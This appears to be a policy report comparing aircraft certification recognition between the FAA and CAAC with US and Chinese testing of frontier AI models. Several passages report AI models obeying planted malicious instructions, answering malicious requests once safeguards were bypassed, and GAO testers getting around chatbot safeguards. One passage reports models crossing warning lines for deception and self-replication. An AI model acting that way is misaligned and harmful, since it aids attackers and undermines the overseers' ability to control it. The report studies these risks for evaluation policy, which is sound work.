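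A manufacturer that can't get enough engines gains little from an additional certificate. An FAA validation of the C919 would not have given Comac any right to American parts, because the FAA has no say over export licenses. Similarly, two national AI evaluators could accept each other's test results while other departments of their governments restricted chip sales to the same developers.

Approval did not guarantee sales for American manufacturers either. The 737 MAX returned to passenger service in China in January 2023, but Boeing did not win a large new Chinese order until May 2026, during President Trump's visit to Beijing. The Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026), in what appears to be an Arabic version of a Bloomberg report, says that the order ended a freeze of almost a decade in Chinese airlines' purchases. The order was smaller than expected. Its timing suggests that the state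 visit mattered more to the sale than any decision the CAAC made in the previous three years.

The same article describes the United States using certification as a bargaining tool against Canada. Earlier in 2026, Trump threatened a 50 percent tariff on Canadian aircraft sold in the United States and said he would withdraw certification from new Canadian aircraft. He kept up the threat until Canada agreed to certify some jets made by Gulfstream, an American company. The Canadian regulator certified Gulfstream's remaining models weeks later. Canada is a close ally of the United States, so a leader might interfere with a regulator's approvals even without hostility between governments.

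### Europe's review of the C919

Europe is a useful comparison because its regulator, EASA, has reviewed the C919. The European Union and China signed their own aviation safety agreement in May 2019, and Comac sought European approval that year, but the pandemic put the plans on hold. Comac restarted its bid in November 2023 and asked EASA to finish by 2026, according to Fortune. Luc Tytgat, then EASA's acting head, said the aircraft was "too new" for the agency to know how quickly it could certify it, and that EASA would have to familiarize itself with the design again.

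In the spring of 2025 his successor, Florian Guillermet, ruled out certification that year and estimated that the process could take three to six years. If he was counting from then, EASA would finish between 2028 and 2031, well after Comac's target. He was also optimistic about the outcome and praised the resources Comac was putting into the work.

Flight tests began soon afterwards. HK01 reported that EASA pilots flew a C919 from Shanghai's Pudong airport in November 2025. Its anonymous source said the agency had found the aircraft safe apart from early issues that needed adjustment, and that software problems affecting how the crew interacts with the aircraft needed only minor corrections. Flight testing is part of the third of EASA's four phases and includes stalls, extreme maneuvers and flight in difficult weather.

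By July 2026 the European test pilots were completing their tests and had found no major hardware risks, according to sources cited in *EU test pilots find 'no major hardware risks' with China's C919 jet* (Chen, 2026). Nobody could say when EASA might certify the jet. Good test flights don't complete a review, because regulators also want evidence of how an aircraft ages. That June, *China's first C919s get critical 'C-checks' as European regulators watch* (Chen, 2026) reported that Chinese airlines had just begun the first deep maintenance checks on their C919s, which were expected to give foreign inspectors data on durability.

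These accounts come largely from anonymous sources who seem close to the project, and Comac would benefit from favorable news. But they are consistent with the public statements of EASA, which has reported no serious defect and has not promised a date.

Meanwhile, a dispute had developed over Airbus. The company delivered fewer airliners in the first quarter of 2026 than in any first quarter since 2009. Its chief executive, Guillaume Faury, blamed this partly on an "administrative topic" that had held up almost 20 aircraft bound for China, and told investors on April 28 that it was resolved. On May 11 the French newspaper La Tribune reported a standoff over certification. Bloomberg reported on May 26 that the CAAC had for months been showing its impatience with the European review of Comac's aircraft by delaying the final approval each new Airbus needs to enter the country and go into service.

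The delay is better established than the motive. Airbus's chief financial officer said the aircraft "had been built and were ready," and that the halt was the main reason the company's inventory had grown by around €5 billion in the quarter. Bloomberg attributed the motive to people who asked not to be named, and Reuters could not at first verify the story. But on June 4, Reuters' *Airbus delivered 81 jets in May after China logjam eases* cited two sources of its own who said China had "appeared" to be putting pressure on European regulators. The CAAC and Comac did not respond to questions. EASA said only that its work on the C919 was progressing with the full cooperation of the Chinese authorities and Comac.

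Cirium, an aviation data company, counted 16 Airbus deliveries to Chinese airlines in the first five months of 2026, against 47 a year earlier. The count probably missed some late deliveries, because Al-Eqtisadiah had published it before May was over. Aviation Today's *Global Avionics Round-Up from Aircraft Value News (AVN)* (2026) used it on June 4 to argue that the slowdown was more than temporary. The same day, Reuters reported that Airbus had delivered 81 aircraft worldwide in May, up from 51 a year earlier, partly because China had released the delayed jets.

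If the CAAC did hold the aircraft to speed up the C919's review, it does not seem to have succeeded. By late July, EASA had announced no certificate or date, and the Airbus jets had been released some time before. The CAAC would also have been using a power that recognition normally leaves with the importing regulator. Each imported aircraft still needs its own approval after the regulator has accepted the design, so the CAAC could stop Airbus's deliveries without disputing any European finding. The 2017 Procedures likewise leave the CAAC to issue Chinese airworthiness certificates for individual Boeings.

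Chinese airlines kept buying from Airbus despite the European delays. In an opinion article, *EU isn't just selling aircraft to China. It's helping strengthen a competitor*, Tang (2026) interprets China Eastern's multibillion-dollar orders as leverage towards a long-term goal. A simpler explanation is that Chinese airlines need aircraft. AviTrader put Chinese demand for single-aisle jets at around 300 a year, while Comac delivered 15 C919s in 2025.

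### Politics, evidence and demand

The European case suggests that the technical work alone is enough to explain why the C919 has no American certificate. Comac still has no European certificate seven years after first approaching EASA, even though the agency has been willing to test the aircraft and has announced no serious flaw. The pandemic accounts for some of that time. If Comac had applied to the FAA in late 2023, when it restarted its European bid, the FAA would probably not have finished by 2026 either. The FAA had put most of the American airliner standard on its confidence-building list, and after the MAX it had good reason to avoid another charge of relying too heavily on others.

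Comac has apparently never applied for an American certificate. The years of testing required do not explain this, since Europe also demanded them and Comac went ahead there. The more likely reason is that an American certificate is worth less to Comac. Zhang Zhonglin, a Chinese aviation worker, told the news site Guancha that approval from either Europe or the United States would achieve the main goal, because EASA's name carries as much weight as the FAA's. Foreign airlines that want a Western certificate may accept the European one. *China's C919 on Malaysia Airlines' radar, but Western certification preferred* (Chen, 2026) reports that an executive at the airline's parent group saw better prospects for the jet once Western regulators had certified it.

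Comac can also sell some aircraft without either certificate. *Beyond Western Validation* (Wu 2026), written for the consultancy Tianlux, counts nine C909s flying for airlines in Indonesia, Laos and Vietnam. A Cambodian airline agreed in July 2026 to buy 20 more. Flights by Comac's two jets reached 12 countries outside mainland China by November 2026, although Chinese airlines operated many of the flights. Nigeria's regulator told Reuters in 2025 that it was considering certifying the C919. These numbers are small, and Wu notes that Gulf airlines continued to place their large orders with Airbus and Boeing. But Comac could not fill even its domestic orders on schedule, so it had little to gain in the short term from opening another market.

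Politics is harder to separate out because it affects that commercial calculation. An American certificate would be worth much more if an American airline could order the C919 without a political fight, and Comac could more easily justify the cost if it trusted Washington to keep supplying the engines. Comac's managers also remember the ARJ21, whose supporters believed that the FAA had stalled for political reasons. If they expected the same treatment, they might never have applied. A company deterred in this way has no refusal or delay on record, so the missing application does not show that politics was unimportant.

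On the available evidence, weak demand for an American certificate is the most direct cause of the stall. Politics is probably the largest influence behind that weak demand, and it has done more damage through engines and orders than through the FAA. Technical doubts would become the main obstacle only after Comac applied. Politics would be the direct cause if documents showed that the FAA had told Comac not to bother applying, or that Beijing had told Comac not to submit its design data to Washington. Nothing published shows either.

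## Who tests frontier models in the United States and China

The FAA and CAAC could negotiate recognition because each already made findings under its own law. By late 2026, several organizations in both countries were testing frontier models, and some had published results on models from the other country. Most of these tests had no legal consequences, and those that did had little to do with the dangers that worry both governments.

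### The American testing center

The main civilian tester in the US government is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but it published its evaluations under the earlier name.

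CAISI tests unreleased American models under voluntary agreements. It signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, so evaluators can measure what a model can do even if the public version would refuse. The tests mainly concern cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons.

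No federal law requires a company to sign such an agreement, and Congress has not given the center a permanent legal basis. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that nobody in the federal government or at the companies is legally obliged to listen to the center. NIST describes the agreements as supporting "voluntary product improvements" and a better understanding of AI within government. A developer whose model tests badly may therefore fix the problem or release the model anyway.

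The center is also small and unstable. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), receives. In April 2026, the White House removed a new director, Collin Burns, after four days. His successor left within months, and the head of NIST has filled in since. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center.

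The FAA and CAAC must report leadership changes like these to each other (1.4.1 of the 2017 Procedures). A Chinese evaluator relying on CAISI would have had to reassess it several times in 2026.

### What CAISI found in Chinese models

The administration's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models and publish the results. CAISI can do this without China's cooperation because the leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, which CAISI downloads and runs on its own servers.

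In September 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its first large evaluation, which compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on American frontier models to obey malicious instructions planted in their work. When evaluators used a common technique for getting around safeguards, the same DeepSeek model answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

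CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. In the same announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report showed that "American AI dominates." A Chinese official would have reason to doubt the independence of an evaluator whose department uses its results to promote American AI, although Lutnick's statement doesn't make the measurements wrong.

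CAISI did a shorter evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025. It judged the model to be the most capable Chinese model at its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1.

In May 2026, CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. It used a statistical method from educational testing that treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. The probability that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ is σ(θ − δ), where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when ability matches difficulty. CAISI estimated these values from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, then compared DeepSeek's ability with that of earlier American models.

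DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 on the resulting scale, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. A 400-point gap corresponds to a tenfold difference in the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times DeepSeek V4 Pro's odds on any given task. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, its model was level with American models only about two months old. CAISI used two non-public benchmarks, whose answers a model was less likely to have seen in training, and committed to its set of benchmarks before it knew the results.

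CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers dangerous capabilities in more depth. GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026, was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a working attack, it scored 21 percent of the available points, compared with 57 percent for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. CAISI ran the American models without their system-level safeguards for this comparison.

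In CAISI's safeguard tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests but never refused while working on ten attack-building tasks. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models. CAISI did not check whether those answers were correct, so the biology test cannot establish how much the model would help someone make a weapon.

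All these reports compare Chinese models with American ones, and none sets a level that a model must reach or stay below. In aviation terms, CAISI has produced test data and an expert assessment but no finding of compliance, because there was no requirement for the models to comply with.

### The halt in publication

In June 2026, administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Ted Budd asked the White House about these reports in a June 26 letter (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). CAISI still released the GLM-5.2 assessment at least three weeks after Budd wrote. Its cover is dated July 8, but it gives Z.ai's market value on July 17.

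The pause may have applied mainly to American models, or officials may have made an exception. In August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, referred to a preliminary evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K3 by CAISI and the British AISI. He also objected that CAISI had stopped publishing on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2026). By November, the Associated Press reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

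If the halt lasts, a foreign government would be asked to rely on work it could not see, whereas the FAA and CAAC can ask for test reports during a technical validation.

### The classified cyber threshold

Executive Order 14409, which led to the pause, gave the leading role in cyber testing to the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, June 2, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The NSA's director decides which models cross the threshold and become "covered frontier models" (section 3(a)).

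Crossing it has mild consequences. Under a voluntary framework, the developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and the two can choose those partners together (3(b)). The order also bars using the section to create a mandatory license or preclearance requirement (3(c)).

The White House finalized the framework in early August, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). It had not published the text by September 10, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

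The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes the order for letting the NSA both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside reviewer to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centers assess the models while government agencies keep the final decision.

But the FAA also writes the airworthiness standards and applies them. The bigger obstacle to recognition is secrecy. The CAAC can make findings under Part 25 because the FAA publishes it. A Chinese evaluator can't test a model against a threshold that the United States keeps secret, and the United States has good reason to do so, since a benchmark for cyberattacks could help an adversary improve its own models.

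### Restrictions in June 2026

The federal government has restricted model releases, though not through this process. In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company couldn't reliably check users' nationalities in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide within hours and gradually restored them after negotiations, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models*. OpenAI also limited access to GPT-5.6 after talks with officials.

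The order to Anthropic resembled a grounding more than a refused certificate, because the models were already in use. CAISI appears to have tested one of them days before the order, but Transformer reports that CAISI's evaluations had little influence and the outcome depended on a struggle among the president's advisers. In August, a group of senators asked which standards the administration used to judge a model a national security risk and which legal authorities it relied on (Office of Senator Warner, 2026). When the FAA grounded the 737 MAX, by contrast, other regulators at least knew the legal process and the type of safety finding involved.

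### Company frameworks, state law and the White House accord

The companies that build American frontier models do most of the testing themselves. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework that describes dangerous levels of capability, such as substantial help with biological weapons, and the safeguards they intend to apply at each level. Each company sets its own thresholds, runs or commissions the tests, decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, and can revise the framework.

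California has given these documents some legal weight. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. The risks include a model helping with biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

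A developer can therefore break the law by ignoring its own framework, but the state does not set the level of danger at which a model fails. The same test result could put a company with a strict threshold in breach and leave one with a loose threshold in compliance. The aviation equivalent would be asking Boeing to write its own version of Part 25 and then fining it for departing from the text.

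The federal accord of September 29, 2026 is voluntary and has less force. Six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence and agreed to internal controls, a team to check that the controls work, and outside audits. The controls are to cover cyber, biological and chemical threats and to stop models from gaining unintended access to computer systems, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The Associated Press noted that the administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies.

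Government auditors have also tested chatbots covertly. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress, got around the safeguards of four American services, each in less than 12 hours, and obtained information that could help with an attack. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that the GAO did not link its detailed findings to individual services and agreed that it had run too few trials to compare them.

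The federal position could soon change. Trump's new Super Intelligence Force has 120 days to report on matters including standards for advanced models, and its charter reportedly raises the question of a legal duty to report security breaches to the government, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Its vice chair, Scott Kupor, said in an interview that the government is not "just going to sit around" waiting for companies' assurances, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. NIST is separately building a platform that will use exclusive test data to grade models in selected areas, according to Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026).

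### China's registration test

China has a compulsory test, but designed it mainly to control the content chatbots give the public. The country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services in July 2023. Article 17 requires a provider to complete a security assessment and register its algorithm if its service could influence public opinion or mobilize people. This covers most chatbots offered to the Chinese public.

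China's working standard is Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service, which a national committee on cybersecurity standards issued in 2024. A national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654-2025, followed. The 2024 document lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group is content that violates "core socialist values," such as calls to overthrow the state. The others cover discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of individual rights, and answers too unreliable for sensitive uses such as medicine.

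A provider prepares at least 2,000 questions covering the 31 risks, draws at least 1,000 of them and checks the answers, at least 90 percent of which must be acceptable. The provider must also show that its service refuses at least 95 percent of a set of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a set that it should answer. The 5 percent limit prevents a company from passing by making its chatbot refuse everything.

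The provider can run the assessment itself or hire someone else, and it submits the results with its registration. Officials may test the service too. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that the Cyberspace Administration was testing models from companies including Alibaba and ByteDance with batches of questions. The regulator had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025. It publishes the names of registered services but not their test results.

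Regulators can order a provider that breaks the Interim Measures to suspend its service (Article 21). The measures do not apply to models that a company develops but does not offer to the Chinese public (Article 2), so a laboratory could train a model with strong cyberattack skills and use it internally without taking this test. The FAA's type certificate covers an aircraft's design, whereas the Chinese registration covers a service built on a model.

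### Chinese tests of frontier risks

Chinese institutions test for the dangers that concern American evaluators, though without a comparable legal requirement. The most detailed public work comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute. In 2025 it published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy that works on AI safety. The framework has "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for risks that the two organizations consider intolerable.

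The laboratory then tested recent models from China and the United States in seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, deception, self-replication and uncontrolled AI research. It found that no model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Some reasoning models crossed the yellow line for self-replication or deception. The researchers could not rule out that most of the models had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks.

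This is the closest Chinese counterpart to CAISI's reports, and it resembles an aviation finding more than they do in one respect, because the researchers compared the models with thresholds they had already described. But the thresholds are the laboratory's own, and no regulator has to act if a model crosses one. Shanghai AI Laboratory also builds its own models. The CAAC stopped running airlines before the FAA was asked to rely on its safety judgments, and an American government would probably want a similar separation between testing models and developing them.

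Other state institutes also run tests. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, has developed a safety benchmark for Chinese models and helped organize voluntary safety commitments by Chinese companies. The national standards committee's AI Safety Governance Framework, first issued in 2024 and revised in 2025, covers loss of human control and the misuse of AI for weapons, but it is non-binding guidance.

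In February 2025, a group of Chinese institutions presented the China AI Safety and Development Association as the country's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Its members include Shanghai AI Laboratory, Tsinghua University and the academy. The association mainly represents these institutions abroad, and its members do the testing. It has no power to approve or prohibit a model, so it is not an AI equivalent of the CAAC.

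### Where the tests overlap

| Country and subject tested | Standard | Tester | Legal effect | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **US:** cyber, biological and chemical capabilities of unreleased American models | No public pass mark | CAISI | None; developers take part voluntarily | Few results |
| **US:** capabilities and safeguards of Chinese models | Comparison with American models | CAISI | None | Several reports, with a halt reported in 2026 |
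| **US:** advanced cyber capabilities | Classified threshold | NSA and other agencies | Designation only; access is voluntary | Threshold and results are secret |
| **US:** catastrophic risks, including loss of control | Each company's framework | The company, sometimes with outside evaluators | California can penalize a company that breaks its own framework | Frameworks and summaries |
| **China:** political and other prohibited content | National security requirements for generative AI, with a 90 percent pass mark | The provider or its contractor, with review by the Cyberspace Administration | Part of the registration that public services need | Names of registered services, but no scores |
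| **China:** cyber, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control | Shanghai AI Laboratory's yellow and red lines | Shanghai AI Laboratory | None | Technical reports |

US and Chinese testing is most alike in cybersecurity. CAISI and Shanghai AI Laboratory both give models practical attack tasks and measure how far they get, and both have tested American and Chinese models. They use different tasks and scales, but engineers at each institution would find the other's methods familiar.

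The two institutions' biology tests overlap less than they appear to. Shanghai AI Laboratory tested models for dangerous knowledge and practical skill, while the biology section of CAISI's GLM-5.2 report measured the model's willingness to answer. A model that knows a great deal but refuses every question could do badly on one test and well on the other without either evaluator being wrong. CAISI probably measures biological capability in its unpublished work, since developers give it models without safeguards, but outsiders can't compare those results.

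Shanghai AI Laboratory tests for loss of control, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions and resists correction, and American companies' frameworks also cover it. CAISI's published reports on Chinese models do not address it. Their closest test measures agent hijacking, in which an outsider plants instructions to misdirect a model, but a model can resist hijacking and still be dangerous on its own. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies AI evaluation, told the Associated Press that there was still no standard process for testing how safely AI agents act in the real world.

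In 2025 CAISI counted repeating Communist Party narratives as a defect, while the Chinese standard treats some departures from the party's positions as a security failure. A chatbot adjusted to pass the Chinese test would therefore tend to do worse on the American one. CAISI's reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 contain no political test. This removes a source of friction, although Khanna regards the omission as a failure to warn the public.

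### Which evaluations have legal force

An airliner found to fall short of the published airworthiness standards normally stays out of service. Only the Chinese registration test comes close to this. It uses a published standard with numerical pass marks, and a public service that fails should not be able to register. The match is imperfect because GB/T standards are formally recommendations, and the legal obligation comes from the Interim Measures. The regulator also has discretion, so a score of 91 percent does not guarantee approval.

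None of the American measures enforces a public standard set by the government. The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic took effect immediately, but nobody outside the government knew what level of capability had triggered it. The NSA's threshold is a standard of sorts, but crossing it does not stop a release. California can enforce a written standard, but the developer writes it.

China's test for prohibited content is currently the only evaluation in either country with both a written standard and legal effect. Under an agreement modeled on the 2017 Procedures, an American agency could in principle apply that standard to American chatbots on China's behalf, as the FAA does with Chinese airworthiness rules, though it is very hard to imagine one agreeing to do so. For biology, cyberattacks and loss of control, both countries have evaluators and a growing body of results, but neither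 has a public requirement that a model must meet before release.

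## Whether one evaluator's result can stand for another's

When the CAAC accepts an FAA finding without a review, it assumes that its own engineers would have reached much the same conclusion. This is reasonable for most brakes and seats, because both regulators work to published standards and a brake performs the same whichever regulator inspects it. Evaluators of AI models have less reason to make this assumption, and governments have already gathered some evidence on how often it is wrong.

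The evidence comes from a network of government AI institutes whose members have run shared tests on the same models since 2024. UK AISI (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member, although CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* counts it among the countries that have set up institutes. The tests therefore show how much evaluators differ when they trust each other and share their code. Evaluators in rival countries would probably differ more.

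### Three institutes test one model

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. They wanted to learn how to test together, so they used public benchmarks that were probably already too easy for the best models, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

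One benchmark, GSM8K, consists of grade-school math problems. The American institute scored the model at 96.4 percent, the British at 94.8 and the Singaporean at 89.9. All three had shown the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, and the Americans and Singaporeans had used the same eight examples. The teams shared their code and logs, read the model's answers together, and found that their software extracted the final answers differently and that they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning. After they fixed these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2 percent.

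Minor software choices had produced a 6.5-point gap, which Singapore would have had trouble noticing alone. If Washington had simply recognized Singapore's result of 89.9 percent, that figure would have seemed to reflect only the model.

The second benchmark, SQuAD 2.0, tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text does not answer. The institutes' score combined the share of the model's answers that were right with the share of the right answers it found. The model scored 73.3 in the British institute's test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 82.7 in the Americans'. This time the scores differed because of the prompts, not because of a mistake. The British gave the model basic instructions, Singapore added four examples, and the Americans asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time refining detailed instructions.

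The 9.4-point gap therefore came from elicitation. If a government had set a threshold at 80, its finding would have depended on whether it recognized the American institute or either of the other two.

### Who marks the answers

The network's later exercises were larger. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' safeguards hold in languages other than English. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents, which are models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks.

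| Exercise | Who ran the tests | Models | Tasks | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | US, UK and Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | Math and reading, plus a 14-language test run by the US alone | Gaps of 6.5 points in math (before debugging) and 9.4 in reading |
| Safeguards by language | Singapore; Japan and Australia reran one language each | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Over 6,000 newly translated prompts; ten languages and five kinds of harm | Safeguards in other languages stayed within about 10 to 15 percent of English |
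| Agents: fraud and data leaks | Singapore; France and South Korea ran variations | Two unnamed models | 156 tasks in each of nine languages | AI judges and human markers disagreed on 15 to 41 percent of tasks, depending on judge and language |
| Agents: hacking | UK, EU and Australia | Two unnamed open models | 119 tasks, with ten attempts at each | Uncertainty remained wide even after ten attempts |

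In the language and fraud exercises, Singapore ran the main tests centrally, and the other institutes translated tasks and marked answers. This avoided many of the differences that had appeared in the pilot, but it also means the exercises provide less evidence about whether separate evaluators would agree.

Disagreement appeared in the marking. Evaluators often use a second AI model as a judge because people can't read thousands of transcripts. In the fraud exercise, one judge model's marks differed from the human markers' on 15 to 36 percent of tasks, and the other's differed on 23 to 41 percent. One task told the agent to move money from stolen accounts to a personal one, and the judge models classified the request as harmless. In other cases, an agent began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question. The human markers failed it for partial compliance, while some judge models passed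 it because it had not finished.

The human markers also disagreed with each other about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name, and whether unblocking a website is always unsafe. Seah and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance on clear pass and fail criteria for ambiguous tasks. Two friendly institutes could probably do that for most tasks, but Washington and Beijing would have more trouble with some, such as a request to get around an internet filter.

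Sharing test code makes evaluators' results agree, but it can also make them wrong in the same way. The three institutes in the hacking exercise used public benchmarks whose practice environments had faults. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 40 percent of one model's failed attempts and 13 percent of the other's. In one task, four of ten attempts failed solely because the instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py". Any evaluator using the same environment would have reproduced the same low score.

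The write-up of the hacking exercise also mistakenly swaps two models' results in its summary of key findings. In the detailed results, Model E did worse when the evaluators raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, while Model F hardly changed. A foreign government that accepted the summary without the underlying data would have drawn the wrong conclusion about both models.

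### How many runs separate two results

Some disagreement between evaluators is due to chance. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide the network published under its new name, NAAIMES, says that a model can solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next, and that its answers can vary even with the temperature at zero, for example because of how the provider's computers group requests. In the hacking exercise, Model F succeeded on some of its ten attempts and failed on others for 45 of the 79 tasks in the easier benchmark.

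Suppose an American evaluator runs a model ten times on a hacking task and sees three successes, and a Chinese evaluator runs it ten times and sees six. The difference could be due to chance rather than a mistake by either evaluator. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, assumes that the model's true success rate was the same for both evaluators. It then calculates the probability that chance alone would divide the nine successes at least this unevenly between the two sets of ten runs.

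There are 167,960 ways to choose which nine of the 20 runs succeed. Of these, 120 × 210 = 25,200 put three successes in the first set and six in the second. More uneven splits in the same direction (two and seven, one and eight, none and nine) add 5,400, 450 and 10, for a total of 31,060. Counting the same splits in the other direction doubles this to 62,120. The probability of a split at least this uneven arising by chance is therefore 62,120 / 167,960, or about 0.37. Researchers usually want a figure below 0.05 before they call a difference real, so these two results do not establish a real difference.

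That does not mean that the evaluators agree. If the true rates were 30 and 60 percent because one evaluator had a much better harness, ten runs each would produce a statistically significant difference only about one time in eight. For an 80 percent chance of detecting that gap, the usual formula gives the number of runs each evaluator needs:

n = (1.96 × √(2 × 0.45 × 0.55) + 0.84 × √(0.3 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4))² / 0.3² ≈ 42

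Here 0.45 is the average of the two rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5 percent limit on false alarms, and 0.84 to the 80 percent chance of detection. Fisher's test is more conservative and requires nearly 50 runs each. The number of runs needed rises steeply as the gap narrows, and separating 30 percent from 40 percent takes about 356 runs each.

Recognition sets an even harder standard, because the importing government wants evidence that two evaluators agree closely. If the true rate is 50 percent for both, each would need about 430 runs to have an 80 percent chance of showing that their rates are within ten percentage points of each other.

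These figures assume that all runs are independent, but repeated attempts at the same task are not. A model that has solved a practice network once is more likely than average to solve it again, so ten attempts at each of 40 tasks give less information about its general ability than single attempts at 400 different tasks. This may be why the uncertainty in the hacking exercise fell over the first five attempts and then leveled off.

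Even experienced evaluators' estimates have wide margins of error. METR, an American nonprofit that tests frontier models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. For OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. A second evaluator could report half or twice METR's estimate and still be within that range.

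Running an evaluation more times reduces only the part of the disagreement between two evaluators that comes from chance. If they use different harnesses, extra runs make them more certain that their results differ.

### What the harness adds

A model's benchmark score can depend on the harness used to test it. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games whose rules and goals the player has to work out without instructions. In September 2026 ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on it with two harnesses. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 percent with one and 99.9 percent with the other.

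The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models, and it lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

The two headline scores also come from different settings for reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts. Comparing the same settings gives a fairer picture:

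| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At the low setting, changing the harness moved the score by 80 points. The model scored higher in OpenAI's harness with no reasoning than in the standard harness at maximum effort.

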